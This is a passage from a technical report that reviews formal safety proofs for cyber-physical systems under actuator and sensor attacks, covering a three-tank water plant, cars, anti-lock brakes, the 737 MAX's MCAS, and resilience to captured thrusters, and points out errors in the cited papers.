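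The water level should stay between 500 and 800 mm in tank 1, and between 800 and 1,000 mm in tanks 2 and 3. A valve starts to open when the water in its tank falls to the lower limit and starts to close when it reaches the upper limit. Opening or closing takes 9 s for MV1 and 7 s for the other two valves, so the level can slightly overshoot the limits. The safe set allows for this with a margin δ. In the tests, a level below 750 mm counted as unsafe, which corresponds to a margin of 50 mm. P1 runs while MV2 is open or opening, P2 runs while MV3 is open or opening, and P3 normally runs all the time.

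Castellanos and colleagues prove that this logic is safe when nobody attacks. Capturing a single actuator is often enough to break it:

| Captured actuator | Held open or on | Held closed or off | With the new pump rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| MV1 | tank 1 overflows | tank 1 runs low | tank 1 still overflows |
| MV2 | safe | tanks 2 and 3 run low | safe |
| MV3 | safe | tank 3 runs low | safe |
| P1 | safe | tank 2 runs low | safe |
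| P2 | safe | tank 3 runs low | safe |
| P3 | safe | safe | safe |

A tank runs low only when a pump keeps emptying it after the inflow has stopped. With P2 off, for example, the water level in tank 3 falls 0.15 mm per second, so an attacker who starts when it is at 800 mm needs about five and a half minutes to bring it down to 750 mm.

"Safe" in this table refers only to water levels. The paper notes that running P1 while MV2 is closed can damage the valve through pressure, but it counts holding P1 on as harmless because the tanks stay within their limits. To rule out valve damage, an operator would need to add a pressure limit to the safe set and redo the proof.

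### The new pump rules and their certificates

The redesign stops each pump when the tank it draws from is low. P3 now runs only while tank 3 is above its lower limit, and P2 stops when tank 2 reaches its lower limit. A similar rule for P1 protects tank 1 if the attacker holds MV1 closed.

For tank 3, with an attacker who can switch P2 on and off at will, the certificate is

B = (L − 800)(L − 1000 − P3·f),

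where L is the water level in millimetres, P3 is 1 when the pump runs and 0 when it doesn't, and f is an allowance for the slow valve.

Just below 800 mm, P3 is off, so the level stays constant if the attacker stops P2 and stays constant or rises if the attacker runs it. B does not increase in either case.

Near the upper limit, P3 is on and MV3 has started to close, but the tank may keep filling until the valve has shut. The upper edge of K must therefore rise at least as fast as the water, so the allowance f grows by 0.30 mm per second plus a small positive number σ. The tank fills at 0.30 mm per second while the valve moves with P2 on and P3 off, which is faster than it ever fills while P3 runs.

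The jump condition requires that f not drop when the valve changes state near the upper limit. So f counts through the valve's four states (opening, open, closing, closed) and allots 7 s to each. It returns to zero when the valve starts to open again, which happens at 800 mm, where the first factor of B is zero anyway. The largest value of f must fit within the margin, which gives the condition

4T(F + σ) ≤ δ,

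where T is the valve's travel time and F is the filling rate. With the measured rates, the condition requires these margins, apart from σ:

| Tank and attack | F (mm/s) | Margin needed, 4TF (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 3, no attack | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| Tank 3, P2 captured | 0.30 | 8.4 |
| Tank 2, P1 captured | 0.29 | 8.1 |

If δ is 50 mm, the filling rate of tank 3 could be almost six times the measured one before the condition failed.

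The certificate for tank 2 has nearly the same form. Below 800 mm the new rule keeps P2 off, so the level can't fall whether the attacker runs P1 or stops it. Without that rule, the tank also needs a margin at the bottom, because P2 drains it while MV2 slowly opens. The printed condition for this margin lacks a minus sign, so it uses the rate of change, −0.28 mm/s, where it should use 0.28 mm/s. With the correct sign, the required margin is 7.8 mm, which is still small.

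The printed model contains a more serious error. Each valve's timer runs continuously but may never exceed the travel time, even when the valve is standing open. A run of the model therefore ends once MV3 has been open for 7 s, although tank 3 takes about 20 minutes to fill, so the theorems, read literally, cover very little of the plant's operation. Stopping the timer whenever the valve is at rest corrects the model, and the certificate for tank 3 still meets all three conditions. The rule for P3 also needs a gap between its off and on thresholds before anyone uses it on a real pump. Both are currently at 800 mm, so the model allows endless switching at that level.

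The rules for P2 and P3 have to work together. If an attacker stops P1, the new rule eventually stops P2 to protect tank 2. Tank 3 then receives no water, so P3 has to stop as well. For this case the paper cites its original proof for tank 3, but that proof assumes that water arrives whenever MV3 is open. The proof with the new rule for P3 applies instead, because it allows any behavior by P2, including being switched off by an attacker or by its own controller.

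In these cases the plant stays safe by stopping water delivery, so an attacker who only wants to interrupt the supply still needs to control just one pump.

The results for the valves are weaker than those for the two pumps, P1 and P2, although the paper's summary lists them together. The certificates cover arbitrary signals to the pumps. For the valves, the paper gives short informal arguments that cover only an attacker who holds a valve fully open or fully closed. It also assumes that the attacker can't skip a valve's travel time, because doing so would put the valve into a warning state and reveal the attack.

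### Tests on the real plant

Castellanos and colleagues ran the pump attacks on the plant itself. With the original programs, stopping P1 or P2 drove a tank below 750 mm. With the new rules, the controllers stopped the next pump in response, and the attacks no longer produced unsafe levels.

The new rule takes very little code. The PLC keeps an array of 16 bits for the pump, each representing a reason not to run it, and starts the pump only if all are zero. The redesign adds another reason.

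However, the published code doesn't match the proved equation. The equation for P2 tests whether tank 2 is low, while the code tests tank 1. A controller that tested tank 1 would fail in the attack the rule is meant for. With P1 stopped, tank 1 fills up, so the bit stays at zero and P2 keeps draining tank 2.

The code probably numbers the devices differently. It also pairs P2 with MV2, although P2 pumps into MV3 in the equations. The paper's plots label the tested tanks L1 and L2 but show a lower limit of 800 mm, which belongs to tanks 2 and 3. In their conference slides, Castellanos and colleagues label the same two tanks L2 and L3. The plant therefore probably ran the right test, but an engineer who copied the published line using the model's numbering would leave tank 2 unprotected. (Generating the check from the proved model avoids such mismatches.)

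Existing safeguards made some of the attacks harder to launch. The PLC's program prevents a pump from running against a closed valve, so Castellanos and colleagues had to alter the program to force the pump on. The supervisory system then raised an alarm because the pump's state didn't match its command. The researchers point out that an attacker between the controller and the pump could forge the command and hide the mismatch by falsifying the reported state.

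They also checked the model against the plant by estimating the flow rates with linear regression and comparing the calculated levels of all three tanks with 50 minutes of recordings. The model followed the recordings closely, while a simulator from 2018 differed considerably. The safety proof depends less on the exact rates than on their signs, for example that the level in tank 3 doesn't fall while P3 is off. A leak would violate that assumption, and a close match during normal operation doesn't rule out a later leak.

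### The attacks that remain

The paper's abstract calls the modified system "secure against arbitrary, single-actuator attacks", but the body makes an exception for MV1. If an attacker holds this valve open, water enters tank 1 faster than P1 can remove it, so changing the PLC programs can't prevent the tank from filling. With P1 running, the level rises by 0.41 mm per second and, starting from 800 mm, passes 850 mm in about two minutes.

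Castellanos and colleagues say that the plant would need a physical redesign in which water enters tank 1 at the rate P1 can remove it, but their measurements suggest that this isn't enough. With MV2 open and both P1 and P2 running, tank 2 still rises by 0.13 mm per second, so it would go from its lower to its upper limit in about 26 minutes. MV2 would then close, and tank 1 would overflow. The inflow has to be low enough for every later stage to pass the water on. Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues include such physical choices in security design with DARIA (Designing Actuators to Resist Arbitrary Attacks), which designs the actuators to limit what an attacker can do.

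The plant is also unsafe, according to Castellanos and colleagues, if the attacker controls two or more actuators, regardless of the PLC logic. An attacker who holds P2 off and P3 on, for instance, empties tank 3, and no other device in the model can refill it or stop the outflow. The paper doesn't work through every pair. If the attacker holds P1 and P2, closing MV3 might still protect the level in tank 2, provided the valve withstands the pressure. (Whether the remaining actuators can overcome the captured ones is a calculation of its own.)

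### The cost, and the alternative of reachability tools

Modelling the plant, adding the attacks and writing the proofs took several months. Castellanos and colleagues automated part of the work with a program that reads PLC code and extracts the conditions under which each actuator switches. They consider the method practical for systems with about 20 to 50 sensors and actuators, but not for a power grid with hundreds or thousands.

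The proofs were written by hand, which also makes errors more likely. A prover such as KeYmaera X would have rejected the condition with the missing minus sign. It might not have caught the faulty timer, because a model that allows too few runs makes a safety claim easier to prove.

Reachability tools require less ingenuity. They start with all the permitted starting states and calculate a region that contains every state the system can reach in a first small time step, under any allowed input. They then calculate the next region from that one, and continue up to a time limit. If no region touches the unsafe set, the system is safe up to that limit. The user of Flow*, a tool for nonlinear hybrid systems, supplies only the step size, the order of approximation and the time limit. The regions also contain some states the system can't reach, and this excess tends to grow with each step, so a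 long calculation can raise false alarms.

The time limit is a serious weakness when the attacker can wait. Suppose an engineer checks the plant's original logic for five minutes with P2 off. Starting from 800 mm, tank 3 falls to 755 mm in that time, so the plant passes. Half a minute later the tank is below 750 mm. A barrier certificate has no time limit. A reachability calculation can prove safety without one only if each new region eventually lies inside those already calculated.

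### Searching for certificates by computer

People who understood how the water plant's valves and pumps interact devised its certificates. Computers can also search for certificates, usually in a loop. One program proposes a function, a second looks for a state in which the function violates the conditions, and the first uses that state to improve its proposal. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes this loop with a neural network proposing the functions. *BarrierBench* (2025) uses language-model agents that look up certificates for similar systems, propose new ones and check them. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write certificates as formulas, so the search isn't limited to a fixed template such as polynomials of a given degree.

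The method that proposes a barrier certificate can be unreliable as long as the check on the certificate is sound. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) warns that a neural network only approximates a barrier and may fail to keep the system inside it, so the check is necessary.

Failing to find a barrier certificate permits no conclusion about a system's safety, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, cite a theorem that every safe discrete-time system has a certificate, but a program tries only certain kinds of function and can miss it.

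To cover attacks, the checker has to search for a bad command as well as a bad state. Alavi and colleagues do the equivalent for disturbances. Their definition of robust safety, like uniform safety, covers every sequence of inputs. An attacker's commands could replace the disturbances if the allowed inputs included every command the actuator accepts.

Alavi and colleagues' method relies on monotonicity, which means that raising a state variable or an input never lowers any later state. In a traffic network, for example, more cars now should never mean fewer cars later. If the only danger is having too many cars, checking the most crowded case in a group of states covers the whole group. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries then grows linearly with the number of variables instead of exponentially. They used the method to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 states.

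This method doesn't apply directly to the three-tank plant, because too little water is as unsafe as too much, and a higher level makes a valve close, which can lead to a lower level later. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but a search on the larger system still has to succeed.

Other methods model attacks explicitly but limit their size. Lin, Chong and Murguia (2025), in *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities [Extended Version]*, use quadratic functions, which reduce the search to matrix inequalities that a computer can solve efficiently. If the existing controller fails the test, their method designs a second one that uses only protected sensors and actuators. The method assumes that the attack signal stays within a bound, which may grow with the system's state. They tested the designs only in simulation.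 *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs for Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) models an attack as a false signal added to the controller's commands and assumes the signal stays bounded over any finite period. Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice, in *Sampling-based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, check a modified barrier condition at a finite set of points and choose the limits on the inputs as part of the design.

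A wide enough bound on the false signal excludes no attack. The car's actuators accept commands from −5 to 2 m/s², so adding a signal of up to 7 m/s² in either direction can turn any command into any other. With a smaller bound, the proof does not cover an attacker who has full control of the actuator.

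## Proving that falsified sensor readings cannot change safety

An attacker who can't send commands to the actuators can still cause a crash by feeding the controller false readings. When the car is 42 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, it needs 40 m to stop. The rule ψ requires at least 42.814 m to allow acceleration, so with correct readings the controller has to brake, and the car stops 2 m short of the obstacle. But if the distance sensor reports 60 m, ψ is satisfied and the controller may accelerate. After 0.1 s of acceleration, the car has 39.99 m left and needs 40.80 m to stop from its new speed of 20.2 m/s. Even if every later reading is correct and the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle at about 2.9 m/s. If the attacker keeps reporting 60 m, the car can accelerate the whole way and hit the obstacle at 23.8 m/s.

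Xiang and colleagues (2021) model this attack by replacing the line dₛ := dₚ with dₛ := *. The equations of motion and the safety condition still use the physical distance dₚ, so the false reading can affect the car only through the controller's decision.

One false reading is enough to crash this car. *Multistep Sensor Attackability in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a method for checking whether a given number of attacks is enough to compromise a system modelled as a sequence of discrete events.

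### Comparing the attacked system with the original

A designer could repair the car and then prove the attacked version safe from scratch, as Castellanos and colleagues did for the water plant. Xiang and colleagues compare the attacked system with the original instead. Let P be the original program and Q the same program with the captured sensors set free. In symbols, robustness of safety is the claim

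if (start → [P] safe), then (start → [Q] safe),

where "start" is the starting condition and "safe" the safety condition.

A system has robustness of high-integrity state if falsified sensor readings do not affect its critical variables, such as a car's speed. These variables have high integrity, while the reading of a compromised sensor has low integrity.

Robustness of safety can be provable even when neither the original system nor the attacked one can be proved safe. For example, a controller might combine readings from three speed sensors into one value that is correct even if an attacker has captured one of the sensors. Everything that depends on that value then behaves the same with or without the attack, so the proof doesn't need to describe that behavior and can succeed even if the equations of motion are too hard for any prover.

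For the same reason, the result does not establish safety on its own. Someone has to establish the "if" part separately, by another proof or by weaker evidence such as tests, and the conclusion about the attacked system is only as reliable as that evidence.

An unsafe system meets the definition automatically, so a system that fails in one run out of a billion would count as robust even if the attack made it fail every time. The proof methods below partly avoid this problem because they prove something stronger than the definition requires.

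*Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) uses "robust" in another sense in the same logic. There, a formula is robustly true if it stays true under infinitesimally small disturbances. This property does not protect against a sensor that reports 60 m instead of 42 m.

### Equivalence over chosen variables

Computer scientists call claims about several runs at once hyperproperties. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) notes that many security properties are hyperproperties, but that relatively few formalizations deal with them. KeYmaera X checks claims about one program at a time, so Xiang and colleagues needed a relation between two programs that they could break down into manageable pieces.

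Programs P and Q are equivalent over a chosen set H of variables if, for every run of either program, the other has a run that makes the same number of passes through the loop and agrees with it on every variable in H at the start and after each pass.

Robustness of high-integrity state means that the original and attacked systems are equivalent over the high-integrity variables. It implies robustness of safety when those variables include every variable in the starting and safety conditions. If a run of the attacked car starts at a permitted distance and ends in a collision, a matching run of the original car starts with the same distance and speed and ends at the same distance, so the original car collides too. Therefore, if the original car is safe, the attacked car is also safe.

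Matching the runs pass by pass assumes that the attacker can't change how often the controller decides. These proofs therefore don't cover an attacker who delays decisions by overloading the processor.

Equivalence is stronger than the definition of robustness because it rules out new outcomes, but it doesn't rule out a change in how often an outcome occurs. If the original system has a rare unsafe run, the attacker may be able to cause it every time, and the original and attacked systems can still be equivalent.

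### Proving equivalence piece by piece

The decomposition technique splits each program into parts, compares the parts and combines the results. In the car with three speed sensors, suppose that the attacker has captured one sensor and the other two give exact readings. The controller begins each pass with a vote. It uses sensor 1's reading if that equals the reading from sensor 2 or sensor 3, and otherwise uses sensor 2's.

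1. The vote returns the true speed with or without the attack, so the two versions of the vote are equivalent over vₛ and vₚ.
2. Neither version touches dₚ, A, B or ε, so these can join the set.
3. The rest of the pass, in which the controller decides and the car moves, is identical in both systems and reads only variables in the set. From equal values it can reach equal values.
4. Since one pass preserves the agreement, any number of passes does.
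5. The set contains every variable in the starting and safety conditions, so the car is robustly safe.

This argument mainly requires reasoning about the vote, which is a few lines long. It doesn't use a stopping distance or involve solving an equation of motion.

Step 3 would fail if a later line of code read sensor 1 directly, for instance to adjust the brake pressure. That reading can't be in the set because it differs between the attacked and original systems. The proof should fail in this case, because the false reading would bypass the vote.

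### Running both systems as one program

Decomposition works well when the attack affects a small part of the system. When a false reading travels through much of the controller, Xiang and colleagues use self-composition, a technique from research on whether programs leak secrets. They put two copies of the system into one program and prove that the copies stay in agreement.

Their example is the car with the captured cabin thermometer, whose reading the thermostat uses. The original copy keeps its variable names, and the attacked copy gets new ones with a subscript 1. One pass of the combined program looks like this:

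```
c := * ;
original controller, which accelerates or brakes according to c ;
c₁ := c ;
attacked controller, which accelerates or brakes according to c₁ ;
{ equations of motion of both cars, running together }
```

The claim is that if vₚ = vₚ₁ and dₚ = dₚ₁ at the start, both equalities hold after every run. This is an ordinary box formula about a single program, with the equalities as the invariant. Xiang and colleagues proved it in KeYmaera X.

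The variable c is needed because the model leaves the choice between accelerating and braking open. If each copy chose for itself, the original car could accelerate while the attacked one braked. After 0.1 s their speeds would differ by 0.7 m/s, although the thermometer did not cause the difference, and the proof would fail for a harmless system. Making the choice once and copying it prevents this failure.

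Both cars must also move for the same length of time, because a physics step in the model can last any time up to 0.1 s. If one car moved at 20 m/s for 0.1 s and the other for only 0.05 s, they would end up about a metre apart. The combined program therefore puts both sets of equations in one block, which starts and stops them together.

Matching the choices means assuming that the attacker can't influence them. Xiang and colleagues justify this assumption for a human driver, whose decisions don't depend on the thermometer's wiring. In a self-driving car, software makes the choice, and the designer may want to find out whether a false temperature can affect that software. The model then has to include the actual decision rule instead of a free choice.

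A proof can also be empty if the program has no run for some sensor reading. Suppose the thermostat's code has branches for temperatures above and below the target, but none for a temperature equal to it. If the attacker reports exactly the target, the attacked copy has no run, so the combined program has none either, and the proof does not cover that reading. Xiang and colleagues therefore require the program to have a run for every value of the low-integrity inputs. A simple check of the code can establish this by confirming that the tests on such inputs cover every case and that the limits on the physics do not depend on those inputs.

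### Anti-lock brakes

Xiang and colleagues applied decomposition to an anti-lock braking system and to an airliner, and self-composition to a car with a shared communication bus.

Anti-lock brakes keep a wheel from locking by releasing the brake when the wheel turns much more slowly than the car's speed implies. The controller computes the slip ratio (v − ωR)/v, where v is the car's speed, ω is the wheel's turning rate and R is its radius. The ratio is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and 1 for a locked one. An attacker can place a thin electromagnetic device near the wheel-speed sensor that cancels the true signal and injects a false one. If there is only one sensor, the attacker then controls the brake decision. Xiang and colleagues add two more wheel-speed sensors and the same vote as before, and prove that the system is robustly safe if the attacker captures only one of the three.

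Proving that an attack cannot change a system's safety does not prove that the system is safe, as the printed model shows. Its starting condition allows a wheel that is already locked at a speed of 100, which violates the safety condition before the controller acts. Its two brake tests also seem to be swapped, so it brakes when the slip is too high and releases when it is too low. The printed system is therefore unsafe even without an attacker, so it meets the literal definition of robust safety even with a single captured sensor, although the paper says it doesn't. The equivalence proof for the three-sensor design is still useful because it does not rely on the starting condition or the brake tests, so an engineer could correct both and keep the proof.

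### The 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX pushes the plane's nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. In many of these planes, it used only one of two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings triggered it repeatedly before two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

Proving that such a plane is safe would require a model of its flight, and Xiang and colleagues describe proofs about similar stabilization systems as an open challenge. They use unspecified symbols for the flight dynamics, the pilots' inputs, the commands of MCAS and even the safety condition. Their model describes only how the software obtains the angle. On each pass, one sensor reports the true angle, the other can report any value, and the software picks one of the two readings. Following Boeing's proposed fix, they then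 change the software to use 0 if the readings differ. MCAS now receives either the true angle or 0, and they conclude that capturing one sensor can't affect safety.

The safety conclusion holds if at least one sensor reading is genuine on every pass, but the printed model doesn't enforce this condition. Its attack lets the left sensor report any value even on passes where the right sensor already reports an arbitrary one, so both could report the same false angle and pass the comparison.

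The "original" system already contains a faulty sensor, so the proof establishes that a forged reading can do no more than a fault could. Either can take away MCAS's input at any moment, and it remains to be shown whether the plane flies safely when that happens.

Real sensors never agree exactly, so the comparison would need a tolerance. The attacker could then shift the angle by up to that tolerance without triggering the fallback.

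### A shared bus

Computers in a modern car often exchange messages over an internal bus. In the third model, one bus carries both acceleration commands and thermostat commands, one message per pass. A header marks each message as 0 for acceleration or 1 for temperature, and the thermostat may use the bus only when the acceleration command hasn't changed. A temperature value meant for the heater could be mistaken for an acceleration command and sent to the motor.

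Xiang and colleagues used self-composition in KeYmaera X to prove that a compromised thermometer can't affect a car's speed, distance or acceleration. Decomposition is awkward for this system because the false temperature travels over the same bus as safety-critical commands. The invariant has to include acceleration because the car keeps its previous acceleration while the thermostat uses the bus.

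The proof doesn't protect variables outside the chosen set. When the thermometer reports exactly the target temperature, the printed code writes no new value to the bus but still marks the message as a temperature command. The thermostat then receives the acceleration value left on the bus. With this report's numbers, an attacker who reports the target temperature while the car brakes steadily could make the cabin cool by 5 degrees per second.

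The attacker in this model can forge only the sensor reading. The proof would not apply to an attacker who took control of the thermostat's computer, because that attacker could send a message with the header 0.

### How much safety an attack can remove

Two systems are either equivalent or not, and even a small error in a reading usually breaks the equivalence. In their 2024 follow-up, Xiang and colleagues measure how far apart the attacked and original systems can get when the attacker can shift readings only by a limited amount.

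If the forward simulation distance is δ, every state that the attacked system can reach lies within δ of a state that the original system can reach. So if the original system always stays at least m away from danger, the attacked system stays at least m − δ away and loses at most the fraction δ/m of its margin. In the cooling system described earlier, δ is 0.3 degrees and m is 4 degrees, so the loss is at most 7.5%.

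The backward simulation distance compares the starting states from which the original and attacked systems could become unsafe. If the distance is δ, every starting state from which the attacked system could become unsafe lies within δ of one from which the original could. The attack can therefore bring the dangerous starting states at most δ closer to the permitted ones.

Differential dynamic logic can express such claims by combining its two kinds of bracket. The formula [attacked]⟨original⟩(at most δ apart) means that for every run of the attacked copy, some run of the original copy ends within δ of it. This is more flexible than self-composition, which fixes in advance how the runs must match.

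For a car with A, B and ε all equal to 1 and a speed reading off by at most 1 m/s, Xiang and colleagues find that the attack removes at most 75% of the forward margin and 71% of the backward margin. For a water tank, they obtain a forward distance of 3 and a backward distance of 0, so the attack makes no additional starting state dangerous. The forward figure overstates the effect, because the water never falls below its equilibrium of 25 lb, with or without the attack.

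A percentage is meaningful only if the original system has a safety margin. The rule ψ has none, because it lets the car stop arbitrarily close to the obstacle. If the speed sensor reads 19 m/s when the car is doing 20, the controller may accelerate 38.78 m from the obstacle, which is too close for the car to stop in time even if it brakes immediately. The designer can fix this by adding 1 m/s to every speed reading before testing ψ. At a reading of 20 m/s, the car must then be at least 47.05 m from the obstacle to accelerate, instead of 42.81 m, and it never accelerates where the original rule, given the true speed, would have forbidden it.

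Some researchers measure robustness in tests instead of proving a bound. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), for example, builds rules about a system's normal behaviour into an AI model. Under four types of sensor attack, the model had the lowest prediction error of the methods compared and satisfied the rules most often. An untested type of attack could still degrade its performance more than these four did.

### Adding sensors

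If the attacker can report any value, no margin is large enough, and the usual fix is redundant sensors. The vote used in the case studies is too fragile because it checks for exact equality between readings. Suppose the car's true speed is 20 m/s, sensors 1 and 3 read 20.03 and 19.98, and the attacker sets sensor 2 to 0. No two readings are equal, so the vote falls back on sensor 2 and returns 0. The car may then accelerate until it is almost touching the obstacle.

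The median, the middle of the three readings, solves this problem. Here it is 19.98. If at most one reading is false and the genuine ones are within an error e of the true speed, the median is also within e, because it is either a genuine reading or a false one that lies between two genuine ones. The attack therefore can't produce a median that unattacked sensors with the same error couldn't, and the decomposition proof works with the median in place of the vote.

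The controller must still allow for ordinary sensor error. If e is 0.05 m/s, it adds 0.05 m/s to the median before testing ψ. At a median of 20 m/s, it then needs 43.02 m to accelerate, about 20 cm more than with perfect sensors.

Taking the median works only if most of the sensors are correct, so it takes three sensors to tolerate one false reading and five to tolerate two. If an attacker controls two of three speed sensors and sets both to 0, the median is 0. With only two sensors, a controller can detect that a reading is wrong but not which one, so the repaired MCAS has to fall back on a default value.

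A more cautious rule for the car's speed needs only one uncompromised sensor. The controller can use the highest of the three readings, plus e, because overestimating the speed never makes the car accelerate when it shouldn't. The attacker can then stop the car by reporting 100 m/s, because ψ would require more than a kilometre of free road. With exact sensors, this design still passes the equivalence test, since the original model also lets the controller brake at every decision. A proof that the attack adds no new behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the car will make progress. Using the highest reading also doesn't work for a water tank that can both overflow and run dry, because an error in either direction is dangerous.

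Duplicating every sensor can be expensive, and an attacker may reach them all. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) points out that earlier work assumed that only some sensors are under attack, and it bounds how far false readings can push the controller's estimate of the plant's state from the truth. (Sensors that measure different quantities can sometimes replace one another too, under a condition that matters for trusted monitors.)

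Another approach keeps the sensors and changes how the controller uses them. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) looks for a version of an existing controller that limits the damage from false readings. In a simulation with four tanks and one falsified level sensor, the new version made two tanks more robust to the attack, but the other two performed worse.

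## Checking whether the remaining actuators can overcome the captured ones

A car whose motor an attacker has captured can still stop if its brakes are stronger than its motor. Suppose the two take separate commands and can act at the same time. If the motor accelerates the car at 2 m/s² while the brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s², the car slows at 3 m/s² and needs 66.7 m to stop from 20 m/s, compared with 40 m when only the brakes act. If the attacker captures the brakes instead, the motor can't replace them.

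A barrier certificate applies to one particular controller. To find out whether any controller could keep the system safe, researchers treat the problem as a game in which the attacker controls the captured actuators and the defender controls the rest.

### What the defender knows when it acts

Consider a craft that moves along a line and has no momentum, so its speed is simply the sum of its two thrusts. The defender controls a thruster of strength 1 and the attacker has captured one of strength 0.5:

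x′ = u + w,  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1,  −0.5 ≤ w ≤ 0.5,

where x is the position in metres, u the defender's thrust and w the attacker's, both in m/s.

Two claims about this craft sound alike:

- There is a plan u that reaches the target whatever w the attacker chooses.
- For every w the attacker chooses, there is a response u that reaches the target.

Under the first claim, the defender commits to a plan before the attack begins. In 60 s the attacker can push the craft up to 30 m to either side of where the plan would have taken it, so the defender can be certain of hitting only a target at least 60 m wide. Under the second claim, the defender can cancel each push as it happens and bring the craft exactly to the target.

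Read literally, the second claim would let the defender know even the attacker's future commands. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) rules this out by defining a target as resiliently reachable if, for every attack signal, the defender has a response that reaches the target and depends at each moment only on the attack so far. The paper's motivating example is a 2021 accident in which a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station. The station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes, and other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel.

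The definition assumes that sensors immediately report the output of every actuator, including the captured ones. An attacker who also controls the thruster's sensor can make the defender's correction add to the attack. Suppose the captured thruster pushes at −0.5 while its sensor reports +0.5. The defender subtracts another 0.5 to cancel a push that doesn't exist, and the craft moves backwards at 0.5 m/s even when the defender uses all the thrust it has left to go forwards. These sensors therefore belong on the list of trusted components.

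### How much slower the system becomes

The craft travels at 1.5 m/s when both thrusters push it toward the target. If the captured thruster pushes the other way, the defender can still guarantee 0.5 m/s, so reaching a target 30 m away takes up to 60 s instead of 20 s.

If the captured thruster has a strength of 1.2, the attacker wins. It can push the craft away from the target at 0.2 m/s or more whatever the defender does. (The water plant's inlet valve, which no software can offset, is a similar case.)

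For systems with many actuators, Bouvier and Ornik use a theorem by Otomar Hájek to turn the game against the attacker into an ordinary control problem. They first find every net push that the defender can still produce after cancelling the worst attack. For the craft, these are the values from −0.5 to 0.5, but at a captured strength of 1.2 there are none. The attacked system can reach a target at a given time if and only if a system without an attacker, using only these net pushes, can reach it at that time.

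Bouvier, Xu and Ornik (2021), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems*, define quantitative resilience as the shortest travel time without the attack divided by the shortest time under the worst attack, for the target that makes this ratio smallest. The craft scores 1/3, and a score of 1 would mean that the attack adds no travel time. Computing the ratio directly means solving four nested optimisation problems. For driftless systems, which stay where they are when all actuators are off, the paper reduces these to a single linear optimisation. *Approximate Energetic Resilience of Nonlinear Systems under Partial Loss of Control Authority* (2025) measures the extra energy instead of the extra time.

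Most systems drift. Bouvier and Ornik's example is a three-room office that the controller has to cool by less than a degree. Cooling can take 2.6 times as long if a worker overrides the door and window of one room, and 4.7 times as long if the worker takes over the central heating and air conditioning. These figures are for one set of starting temperatures. For all starting temperatures, Bouvier and Ornik give limits of 6 and 10 times, but the printed theorem behind those limits takes the larger of two bounds where its proof supports only the smaller. The error is visible if the craft is given a current that carries it towards the target at x = 0, so that x′ = −x + u + w. From 1 m away, the attack makes the trip take 2.15 times as long, while the printed theorem implies that the attack makes no difference.

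### The margin that a delay requires

Suppose the defender's response to each push arrives τ seconds late. The defender uses u(t) = z(t) − w(t − τ), where z is the thrust left over for travelling. Adding up the motion until time T gives

x(T) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵀ z(t) dt + ∫ w(t) dt, with the last integral running from T − τ to T.

By time T, the defender has cancelled all of the attacker's pushes except those from the last τ seconds, which can shift the craft by at most 0.5τ metres. With a delay of 2 s, the defender can therefore guarantee that the craft ends within 1 m of the target, and a craft that must not touch a wall needs a planned path that stays at least 1 m from it. No strategy can guarantee a smaller error, because the defender chose every command up to time T without knowing what the attacker did in the last 2 s.

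The defender can use the same reasoning to manage without a sensor on the captured thruster. If the defender measures the craft's position every 0.1 s and sets its own thrust to return the craft to the target by the next measurement, the attacker can't push the craft more than 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m from the target.

Bouvier, Panag and colleagues derive the margin for linear systems with drift in *Delayed resilient trajectory tracking after partial loss of control authority over actuators* (2023). If c is the strongest push from the captured actuators and displacements grow at a rate of at most μ, a margin of (c/μ)(e^(μτ) − 1) is enough. As μ approaches zero, this becomes cτ, the same as for the craft. If the craft's displacement grew by 10% per second, a 2 s delay would require a margin of 1.11 m. The push to be cancelled would also grow during the delay. After about 6.9 s, cancelling it would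 take the trusted thruster's full strength, so the defender would lose with any longer delay.

They apply the theory to a 600 kg spacecraft that circles a satellite to inspect it and must stay at least 50 m away. In simulation, the spacecraft follows its planned path closely despite the delay and one captured thruster. But it can tolerate the capture of only one particular thruster out of its five. For two of the others, the attacker only has to switch the thruster off, because no other thruster pushes in that direction. Each of the last two has an opposing thruster of exactly equal strength, so cancelling a full push leaves no thrust for steering in that direction.

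### A fighter jet with a captured control surface

*Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) tests a model of a fighter jet with four controls: the canard (a small wing near the nose), two elevons on the main wing, and the rudder. The goal is to stop the jet from rolling, pitching and yawing. The numbers below are each control's effect per unit of deflection.

| Captured control | What the other controls can do | Can the jet recover? |
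|---|---|---|
| Canard (pitch 1.65) | The elevons together produce a pitch of 2.55 | Yes |
| One elevon (roll 4.24, pitch 1.27) | The other elevon cancels the roll, but doubles the pitch, which the canard can't offset | No |
| Rudder (yaw 0.88) | The elevons together produce a yaw of 0.56 | No |

The "yes" depends on the model's cap on the total energy of the attack over the whole flight. An attacker who fully deflects the canard uses up that energy in about 1.1 s. In the model, the canard can turn by up to 55 degrees and the elevons by only 30. At those limits, the canard produces more pitch than both elevons can cancel. Without the energy cap, an attacker who held it there would keep the jet pitching at about 0.5 radians per second, or 29 degrees per second. Bouvier and Ornik call the energy cap their most limiting assumption.

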